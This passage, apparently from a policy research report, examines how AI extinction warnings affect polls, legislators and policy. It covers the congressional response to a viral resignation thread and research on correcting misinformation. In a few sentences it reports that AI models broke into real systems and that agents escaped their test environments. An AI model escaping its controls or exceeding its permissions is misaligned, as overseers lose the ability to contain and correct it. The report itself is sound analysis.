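A voter might put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. In a poll by The Argument, a political magazine, she would say that extinction is not likely. In Quinnipiac's poll, she could truthfully say that she is very concerned, because a 5% chance of everyone dying is terrible. She might hesitate over the answer "moderate" in Politico's poll. She would appear on different sides in different polls without having changed her mind.

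Quinnipiac's wording also makes agreement easy. It asks about a potential threat from future AI, and a person can be "somewhat" concerned about nearly anything. The question in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers every technology, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so it should get at least as many worried answers as a question about AI alone. Yet its figure is far below Quinnipiac's. Some of the gap may come from the months between the two polls, but it could also come from Quinnipiac naming AI, or asking about a threat to survival rather than the end of the human race.

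The answers a poll offers matter as much as the question it asks. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% do. Quinnipiac reports no such middle answer, and its "more harm than good" figure is some 15 points higher, though the questions also differ, since Quinnipiac asks about daily life and Gallup about society. Support for halting AI also varies with the options. In Politico's poll, 48% supported a pause in development. Quinnipiac's four options included slowing down, which 47% chose, while only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

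### Believing it and ranking it

Salience is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, and it can be low even when the person holds a dramatic belief about the issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

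If 27% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity, and 25% thought so without ranking AI as a top issue, then about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who held the belief. About 4% of all voters ranked AI as a top issue without holding the belief, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. So people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue, and the small gap may not be real because the published figures are rounded. About two-thirds of the voters who did rank AI as a top issue did not think extinction was likely, so they must have had other reasons.

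But "don't care" is too strong. Each voter could name only two issues, so someone who chose the cost of living and health care may have put AI third. People may also leave out a danger because they can't see what a politician would do about it or because it seems decades away. Some people probably also say "likely" to a pollster without having thought about the question before, in which case the 27% is the surprising number.

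In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. In various polls, about 60% of people said they worried about losing control of AI. That figure had held steady for years, but no mass movement had formed.

People are similarly more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people worried that their own might become obsolete. The strongest reaction was to a more local issue, with Americans opposing an AI data center in their community by 65% to 24%. Most opponents cited electricity costs and water use. That fits the message tests, since people see their electricity costs every month.

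Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, expects salience to change suddenly when a theoretical danger becomes real. He compares it with abortion in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Jain's poll came before OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken into real systems, and before Coxon's thread. By October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held that view and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said this about protecting workers.

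Those opinions are strong, but people gave them in response to questions about AI. A question about the most important problems facing the country, asked before and after September, would measure salience better.

The September polls do count against one prediction in the message study. Trippenbach and colleagues expected that bold talk of extinction would catch people's attention but that most would then dismiss it. In Politico's poll, only 22% saw little or no risk, and only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as marketing. People seem to have taken the warnings seriously, though that doesn't mean they acted on them.

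The polls are also consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's findings on distraction. In a Quinnipiac poll taken weeks after the most-viewed extinction warning yet, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves.

### Why a poll cannot isolate one story

The thread's effect on public opinion is hard to isolate because other events in the weeks around it could also have changed minds. Anthropic disclosed the last of its security incidents, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, AI shares fell, and OpenAI published its solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Most people who heard about Coxon probably heard about several of these events, often in the same article.

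The effect of one story may also be too small for a poll to detect. Suppose 40% of American adults heard about the thread, and it persuaded one in twenty of them that AI would do more harm than good. That is more than five million people, but it would raise the national figure by only two points, well inside the margin of error for a comparison of two polls.

Asking people whether they saw the thread would not be enough to show that it changed their minds. Those who saw it are more likely to follow AI news, and many of them were already worried, so any extra worry among them would partly reflect who uses X. It is better to interview the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,330 Americans in February and March, and 1,241 of them answered again in June and July. A similar panel with a second round in late September could show who had changed their minds,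 and whether those who had seen the thread changed more than people who started with the same views. Even then, something else that those who saw the thread had read could explain the difference.

Pollsters respond to the news as well. Quinnipiac cited "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when it introduced its September results, and Politico and CBS asked about AI destroying or harming people that same month. A reader who sees three polls about extinction in two weeks, and none in the spring, may conclude that the fear is new when only the questions are new.

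A national average can also stay steady while groups within it move apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference. The change of president may have mattered more, since Trump opposes slowing AI down and people often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. The divide was narrower in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and equal shares of each were almost certain of it.

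## Do these stories change what policymakers believe and do?

A story can reach policymakers without changing public opinion. About forty hours after Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread, Senator Bernie Sanders announced on X that he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. That was too soon for any poll to have measured the thread's effect on public opinion. Politicians see viral posts themselves, hear from worried constituents, and guess what voters will want.

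Experiments show that stories about AI get legislators' attention about as well as facts do. There is much less evidence that stories change legislators' beliefs. The stories that most plausibly influenced governments are the 2023 extinction warnings in Britain, the story of a race with China, and Coxon's thread. In each case, much of the policy that people credit to the story was under way before the story spread widely.

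### Attention, belief, position and policy

Policymakers can respond to a story with attention, a change in belief, a public position or enacted policy. Attention means reading about a subject, asking about it or mentioning it. Belief is what policymakers think is true, and a public position is what they say, vote for or cosponsor. In Congress, cosponsoring means signing a colleague's bill as a supporter. Enacted policy is the law, rule, budget or new agency that results.

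Policymakers' actions can differ from their beliefs. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior Democrat on a congressional committee who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a new select committee on AI because it would spare their own staff the work of learning the subject. Support for the committee therefore doesn't show that a lawmaker agreed with Coxon. Conversely, a legislator who is convinced of a danger can do little if party leaders won't schedule a vote.

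Most bills never become law. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), members introduced more than 150 AI bills in one recent Congress, and none became law. A promise to introduce a bill is therefore good evidence that a legislator is paying attention, but weak evidence that policy will change.

### Six emails to 7,300 legislators

The main experiment on AI stories and policymakers took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's launch. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the results for more than 7,300 offices.

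Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails combined three kinds of content with two frames, which presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest got only background on the think tank and a link to its website, as a control. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

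All the emails included an invitation to a December 2021 webinar for state legislators. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The gap is too small to show that stories work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information. They give the effect of stories as 30% in a summary for a London School of Economics blog. All three figures are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 in 100 offices that got a story would have.

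The ethics frame drew as much engagement as the competition frame from legislators of both parties. Schiff and Schiff had not expected this, because so much official talk about AI is about innovation. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any AI law. The second result suggests that the emails worked best where the subject was new. Legislators have seen many stories about AI since then, so the same emails might have less effect today.

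Engagement measures attention. The experiment did not survey the legislators' views on AI afterward or track their votes. A click takes little effort, and an aide may have made it. A legislator might also open a story about a wrongful arrest because she already works on policing, or because she doubts the story. Part of the effect may come from the control email, since few people want to read a think tank's page about itself.

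The result is still evidence against the common assumption that legislators wait for experts to explain technical subjects. It does not show how a legislator reacts to a story that everyone is talking about, because the emails arrived once, from one sender, and contained no warning of catastrophe.

### What legislators thought in 2021

Schiff and Schiff followed up the emails with a survey of the same legislators. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that they invited 7,355 people and that 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. The respondents resembled the country's state legislators fairly well, but included slightly more Republicans. They were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, since they had chosen to answer questions about it.

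The survey measured belief directly, which the email experiment did not, but it did so only once, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. It also gives little evidence of whether the earlier emails had an effect, because there were six versions and only about 21 of the respondents would have received each one.

Jacobson and colleagues found support in both parties for regulating AI, including through kinds of regulation that usually divide them. They also studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. In their account, neither party was yet identified with the issue, legislators trusted academics who spoke for neither side, and sponsors could choose which established policy area to put a bill in, a practice Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". These opportunities shrank after 2022, as lobbyists organized and AI became tied to subjects on which the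 parties already disagreed.

This suggests that a story can affect policy without changing anyone's opinion of AI. The story of Robert Williams makes AI a policing issue, and the parties have fought over policing for decades. A story about China makes it a national security issue, where they agree more often. Either story can affect which committee gets a bill and who turns up to oppose it.

### Does Congress follow the public's conversation?

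Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether members of Congress take up subjects after the public does. He collected 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Software sorted these texts by frame. The innovation frame covers growth and jobs, the ethics frame covers matters such as bias and human rights, and the competition frame covers the contest with China.

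| Source | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congress tweets | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are high because a long article can easily mention all three.

Schiff used statistical models to test whether one group's past posts help predict another group's later ones. Public attention to AI did predict attention in Congress, and this was the strongest link among the public, the media and policymakers. That is unusual, since an earlier study of 100 policy topics found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. But when Schiff analyzed each frame separately, the public led Congress only on innovation. Advocates of public participation often argue that ordinary people should have a particular say on the ethics of AI. Ethics made up a far larger share of tweets by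 members of Congress than of the public's, but the public's tweets about ethics did not predict theirs.

Schiff warns that his methods can only hint at causes. If a company released an impressive product, thousands of people might post about it that day and senators' offices a week later, and the public would seem to have influenced the senators. The congressional data are also sparse. Members posted about 41 tweets a month on AI, and about five a month on competition with China, so the study could easily have missed a real influence on how often they used that frame. Tweets show what members pay attention to, and a senator who posts about AI more often has not necessarily changed her mind about it.

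### Persuading legislators about other things

Experiments on other subjects have gone further and examined what legislators believe, support and enact. They suggest that who provides the information matters a great deal.

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) worked with an aide to a state legislature's Veterans Caucus, who briefed legislators individually on randomly chosen bills. Legislators were 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it. When the aide pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, support for it fell. The briefings mainly persuaded legislators who already leaned toward the bills, so they also drove the two sides further apart.

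Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, then ran similar tests with lobbyists. In the first of four experiments, a disabled veteran who was well known in the legislature met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him, and an aide gave other members the same information. The veteran had no detectable effect. The aide raised support by more than 10 percentage points in a simple comparison, and by 4 points after adjusting for which bills each group heard about. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a different state and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. The emails had no detectable effect either. In the last experiment, no legislators tweeted, whether or not the lobbyist had emailed them.

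Stories can also backfire. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) showed state legislators messages in favor of public spending on childcare, including a story built around shared values. The team's earlier research had found that such a story raised support among the public, but among legislators, stories could weaken it. Winett and colleagues note that legislators have to think about costs, trade-offs and political consequences, while the public tends to think about what families need. An advocate who tests a story only on voters may therefore misjudge its effect on legislators.

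The strongest evidence that information can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy studies and updated their beliefs after seeing them. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending such letters.

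| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Attention | Stories +34%, expert information +28% |
| Winett and colleagues | Stated support | Stories could weaken it |
| Zelizer | Public position | An aide's briefings: +60% |
| Camp and colleagues | Public position | Lobbyists: no effect; an aide: +4 points |
| Hjort and colleagues | Belief and enacted policy | Beliefs changed; policy adoption +10 points |

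A reminder letter costs little, few people oppose it, and a mayor can approve it alone. None of this is true of regulating AI companies. Also, the Brazilian mayors were given research findings rather than stories. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with a story and tracked whether the story led to a law.

The results from the veterans' bills may help explain why Coxon's thread got a response in Washington that earlier warnings did not. Advocacy groups had warned legislators about AI for years, but legislators tend to discount what advocates tell them. Current Anthropic employees who agreed with a critic of their own company may have seemed more like the aide than the lobbyist. That is a guess, since lawmakers heard from the employees, the press and the advocates in the same few days.

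### Extinction warnings and the 2023 summit

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI on May 30, 2023. Eight days later, the British government announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the statement led to the summit.

Some of the policy is older than the stories, however. Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that the government took seriously the long-term risk from highly capable AI that does not share human aims. In mid-March 2023, about a week before the open letter that called for a pause, the government announced a taskforce on the large models that chatbots run on, and in April it gave the taskforce £100 million. On May 24, six days before the extinction statement came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's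 account of the meeting mentioned existential threats.

The warnings probably changed the government's emphasis. At the end of March it published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no immediate new law. By October, Sunak was quoting the extinction statement in a speech, though he added that people should not lose sleep over it. He also had other reasons to want a summit, including hoping to give Britain a leading role in technology after Brexit.

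One appointment offers clearer evidence of influence. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published a widely read essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like AI", and in June the government put him in charge of the taskforce. Appointing someone who has told such a story can bring its ideas into government, whether or not the story persuaded the ministers who made the appointment.

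At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. But Sunak said in the October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and his government passed no law on such models. At most, then, the extinction warnings changed what ministers said and had some influence on an agency that the government had begun planning before the warnings became famous.

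### The race with China

The story that the United States is in a race with China has probably had more effect on American AI policy than any warning about the technology itself. In this story, whoever builds the best AI first will be richer and militarily stronger, so slowing down is dangerous. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. By 2020 a congressional task force was calling the prospect of losing to China a "significant economic and national security threat". Schiff calls the agreement between the parties on this point remarkable.

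The story of AI as a military and economic competition did not need to go viral to reach policymakers. In Schiff's data, this was the least common of three frames in tweets by the public and by Congress. Schiff suggests that on this subject, policymakers may listen more to specialists in private than to the public. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

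Vice President JD Vance's comments on *AI 2027* show how a warning about losing control of AI can become part of the story of a race with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead writer, had discussed it on the podcast of the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. In May 2025, Vance said on the same podcast that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

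Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, a long and alarming forecast, within about seven weeks of its publication, but there is little sign that it changed his position. In a speech in Paris that February, before the forecast came out, he had said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. In *AI 2027*, fear of China is the main reason the fictional company and government give for not slowing down. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant this as a warning about racing, but a reader who already believed in the race could take it as confirmation.

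Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that such stories narrow the choices that governments consider. They compared a text from an organization that warns of extinction, a manifesto for faster progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and a statement by researchers who study AI's present harms. In their reading, each presents AI's path as largely fixed, which leaves central control, no regulation or a sense that reform is futile. Their evidence is these three texts, so it shows what the writers consider possible but not whether officials think the same way.

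The history of chip policy suggests that the race story can be used to support opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the contest with China when it restricted chip sales. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to Chinese customers, and officials who favored such sales argued that America would win by keeping China dependent on American technology. The race story is harder to reconcile with a pause, as Vance's answer shows, unless China agrees to pause as well.

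Trump used the race story against Coxon's warning too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said he was worried about what would happen if America lost the AI race, not about AI causing extinction. In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) reported that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. His view matters more than any one senator's because a president can veto a bill.

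### Congress after Coxon's thread

The thread got Congress's attention. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported two days later that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and included lawmakers who rarely take a strong part in debates about AI. Solender counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, calling for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI about eleven hours after Coxon's first message, judging by the timestamp in her post's ID.

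Some people who dislike AI companies thought the reaction was a mistake. In a left-leaning magazine, Wimbish and Dayen (2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*) argued that the government could use existing laws. They also suggested that AI companies' heavy spending might explain their interest in slowing down better than concern about safety did.

Many of the proposals members put forward that week were not new. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had already introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Moran himself urged caution and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The following week, Republican Senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).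 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. They had been proposing AI rules together since 2023.

Democrats were also writing AI bills well before September. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) dates from early June. The same week, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft to override state AI laws for three years was joining a growing number of such proposals.

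It is harder to tell when work on the Sanders and Casar bill began. In December 2025, Sanders had already called for a halt to building new data centers. Less than four hours after he announced the bill, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll about it, so pollsters must have asked voters about the proposal before it was public. That suggests the bill was in preparation before the thread appeared, though online pollsters can work overnight and the thread was two days old by then.

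### The Senate bill that nobody had seen

The News International credited Coxon with much more. It wrote that his resignation got Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind the same legislation, which years of hearings had not done, and it called Cruz a co-sponsor.

Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, confirmed on the television program *The View* and on X that the senators were working on a bill. But by late July Thune, the Republican majority leader, had already told Reuters that he had spent "quite a while" on it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz had also canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess. The talks were at least six weeks old when Coxon resigned.

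The negotiators had not published the bill's text, so readers cannot check its terms. Reuters got them from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, all unnamed, and Stan relayed them. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz had wanted that long before Coxon became known, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure he had championed against state AI regulation.

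Cruz's description of the bill's purpose also doesn't match the thread well. He wrote that the bill concerned biological and nuclear threats, while Coxon's main fear was an AI that improves itself and escapes human control.

The thread may have sped up the talks for a few days. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. They had not done so by September 16, when *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

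They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. There was also little time left for a deal, since the House planned to sit for only four more days before the election. Solender found that many Democrats were already talking about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Those Democrats had little reason to accept a compromise in September, and the public alarm may even have strengthened their bargaining position.

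### What had changed by December

The measure with the best chance of passing before the election was about electricity bills. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless" and described the warnings of catastrophe as unlikely to move Congress or Trump. But the Superfund law came about two years after the first alarm at Love Canal, so it is too early to say that the warnings have failed.

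Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is the best candidate for a policymaker who changed position. Earlier in 2026 she cosponsored a bill to have a federal agency develop voluntary standards for testing AI. On October 7 she proposed much stricter requirements, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The government and outside groups would continuously test advanced models, which would also undergo independent audits. Developers would have to report safety incidents, and penalties might include criminal ones.

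Cantwell's plan covers loss of control, AI agents that escape their test environments, and unsafe self-improvement, which is close to what Coxon feared. But agents had escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, and this would have given Cantwell reason enough to want stricter rules even if Coxon had never posted anything. The election gave her another reason, because she stood to become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles, but the plan had no legislative text. An aide told Roll Call that enforcement details would have to come later.

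| Proposal | Before the thread | After the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Lieu and Moran's House bill | A second bill, in the Senate |
| Federal testing | A bill for voluntary standards | Cantwell's plan for compulsory tests, without bill text |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Talks under way | Talks stalled |
| A pause | Sanders's call to halt new data centers | Sanders and Casar's promised ban on superintelligence |

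Three months after the thread, Congress had passed none of the proposals in the table. By December, Democrats had won control of the next Congress, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that they wanted action on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches that were still in committee. Sanders was still asking colleagues for a pause.

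If the new Congress passes an AI law in 2027, people will probably credit Coxon. Comparing the law with drafts from before September would help check whether they are right. If it sets testing standards and overrides state rules, it will look much like what members were already negotiating in June and July. If it restricts AI's ability to improve itself, the events of the autumn will have had more influence, though it would still be hard to separate the effect of the thread from that of the models that broke out of their tests.

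## Which corrections have worked?

In experiments, people who read a correction believe the false claim less than people who don't, but usually still more than if they had never heard it, and the improvement often fades. Nearly all of this evidence comes from politics, health and invented news reports. No randomized trial seems to have tested a correction of a viral story about AI, so the best evidence there comes from tracking what happened after real corrections, such as those about chatbots' water use and GPT-5's supposed mathematical discoveries.

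### The warehouse fire

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave students a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. The fire might have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later read that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that it was empty.

Both groups remembered the messages about equally well, but the students who had read about the flammable materials kept using them to explain the fire. This is the continued influence effect, and here it was very large, at about 1.5 standard deviations.

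Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four answers according to how plausible they were. Of the 60 points, the control group gave 15.8 to answers that fit the false report, about what an even split would produce. The group that read both the report and its correction gave 21.7. This difference is less than half the size of the original effect, and with so few participants the true value could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.3 standard deviations.

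Johnson and Seifert considered two reasons why people might still rely on a claim after it is corrected. The correction can leave a gap in the story. An empty closet does not explain the explosions, for example, and people go back to the old cause when they have no other. Or the mere mention of flammable materials may bring them to mind. Johnson and Seifert found that the effect shrank when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson, which supports the first explanation. Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers reported evidence for the second in 2019. People who read only the correction, which named the paint and gas cylinders, blamed them as often as people who had read the false report first. Laurent and colleagues point out that this result could also mean the correction had worked completely.

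Warning people in advance helps too. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning that misinformation can keep influencing people after it is corrected reduced that influence. Combining the warning with an alternative explanation of what happened reduced it further but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that news reports are not always checked was less effective than the detailed warning.

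### How much a correction helps

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, a correction did not quite cancel the false claim's effect. The remaining effect was a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, far smaller than in the warehouse experiments.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late, and all three are often true of viral AI stories.

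Researchers have disagreed about how to summarize the evidence on correcting false claims about science. In 2023 Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded from 75 studies that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful", with an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined how far a correction lowered belief with how much false belief remained afterward, and counted the remaining belief as a negative number.

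Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to lose gives zero, as if the diet had done nothing. When he separated the two kinds of result, Simmons calculated that corrections improved beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations. He also advised against relying on any of these averages, since the underlying studies differ so much.

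In a published reply, Chan and Albarracin (2025) put the improvement at 0.39 standard deviations and wrote that they had never suggested corrections had no effect. They had used "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it. With an improvement of that size, the average person who reads a correction ends up closer to the truth than about 65% of people who read only the false claim. The real figure may be lower, because the data suggest that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed.

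The two sides even disagreed about how often others had misread the 2023 paper. Of 52 papers that cited it, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín rechecked the same 52 and counted six. The practical disagreement is small. Two weeks after the exchange appeared, Albarracín and one of the critics, Briony Swire-Thompson, were co-authors of a consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025).

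Political beliefs are harder to correct. *Fact-Checking* (2020), another meta-analysis, found that political fact-checks had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, and a much smaller one when they contradicted what people already believed.

### Why "backfire" proved rare

A 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler popularized the idea that correcting people makes them believe a false claim more strongly. They showed students mock news stories with and without corrections. In two of their five experiments, a correction strengthened the false belief among the people most inclined to hold it.

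*Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes how readers and reporters overgeneralized this result, taking it to show that all corrections do harm. Other researchers found no backfire in numerous experiments, and a later study they ran with Nyhan and Reifler found none either.

Unreliable survey questions may have produced some of the apparent backfire effects. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) documented this link. If people answer a question differently from one day to the next, some will move toward the false claim after a correction just by chance.

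Nyhan thinks false beliefs last for more ordinary reasons. One is that the effect of a correction fades. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the number had fallen back to where it started. Another is that corrections often don't reach the people who saw the false claim. Of the Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check.

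### Comparing the methods

Writers on misinformation have recommended the "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* reports two experiments on cancer myths with 1,046 people. The sandwich worked no better than stating the myth and then refuting it, and both worked well. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion after four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

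Who delivers the correction and how thorough it is probably matter more. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (Altay et al., 2025) tested brief replies from other social media users in Brazil, India and Britain. The replies had small effects, and adding a link to a fact-check made them barely more effective.

**Prebunking** means warning people about a false claim, or a misleading technique, before they meet it. Advocates compare it to a vaccine because people see a weakened form of the claim along with the reasons it is wrong. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested it on 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 American election in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*.

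People in the treatment group either read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot that drew on the same material. Both rebutted rumors about noncitizens voting or errors in the voter rolls. The control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real published articles that made the false claims, and rated how much they agreed with those claims from 0 to 10.

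Agreement rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the treatment group, a difference of 0.32. One to three weeks later, after the election, the difference was 0.20. Trust in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but that gain was no longer clear after the vote, when people's confidence depended heavily on whether their side had won. The chatbot did not clearly outperform the article, but only 624 people were in the article condition, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), an earlier study by the same team, also found effects that lasted at least a week.

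Surprisingly, the treatment reduced belief in rumors that participants had not read about by 0.48 points, more than it reduced belief in the rumors it rebutted. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of broader resistance. Another possible reason is that participants had just read articles promoting the rebutted rumors and none promoting the others.

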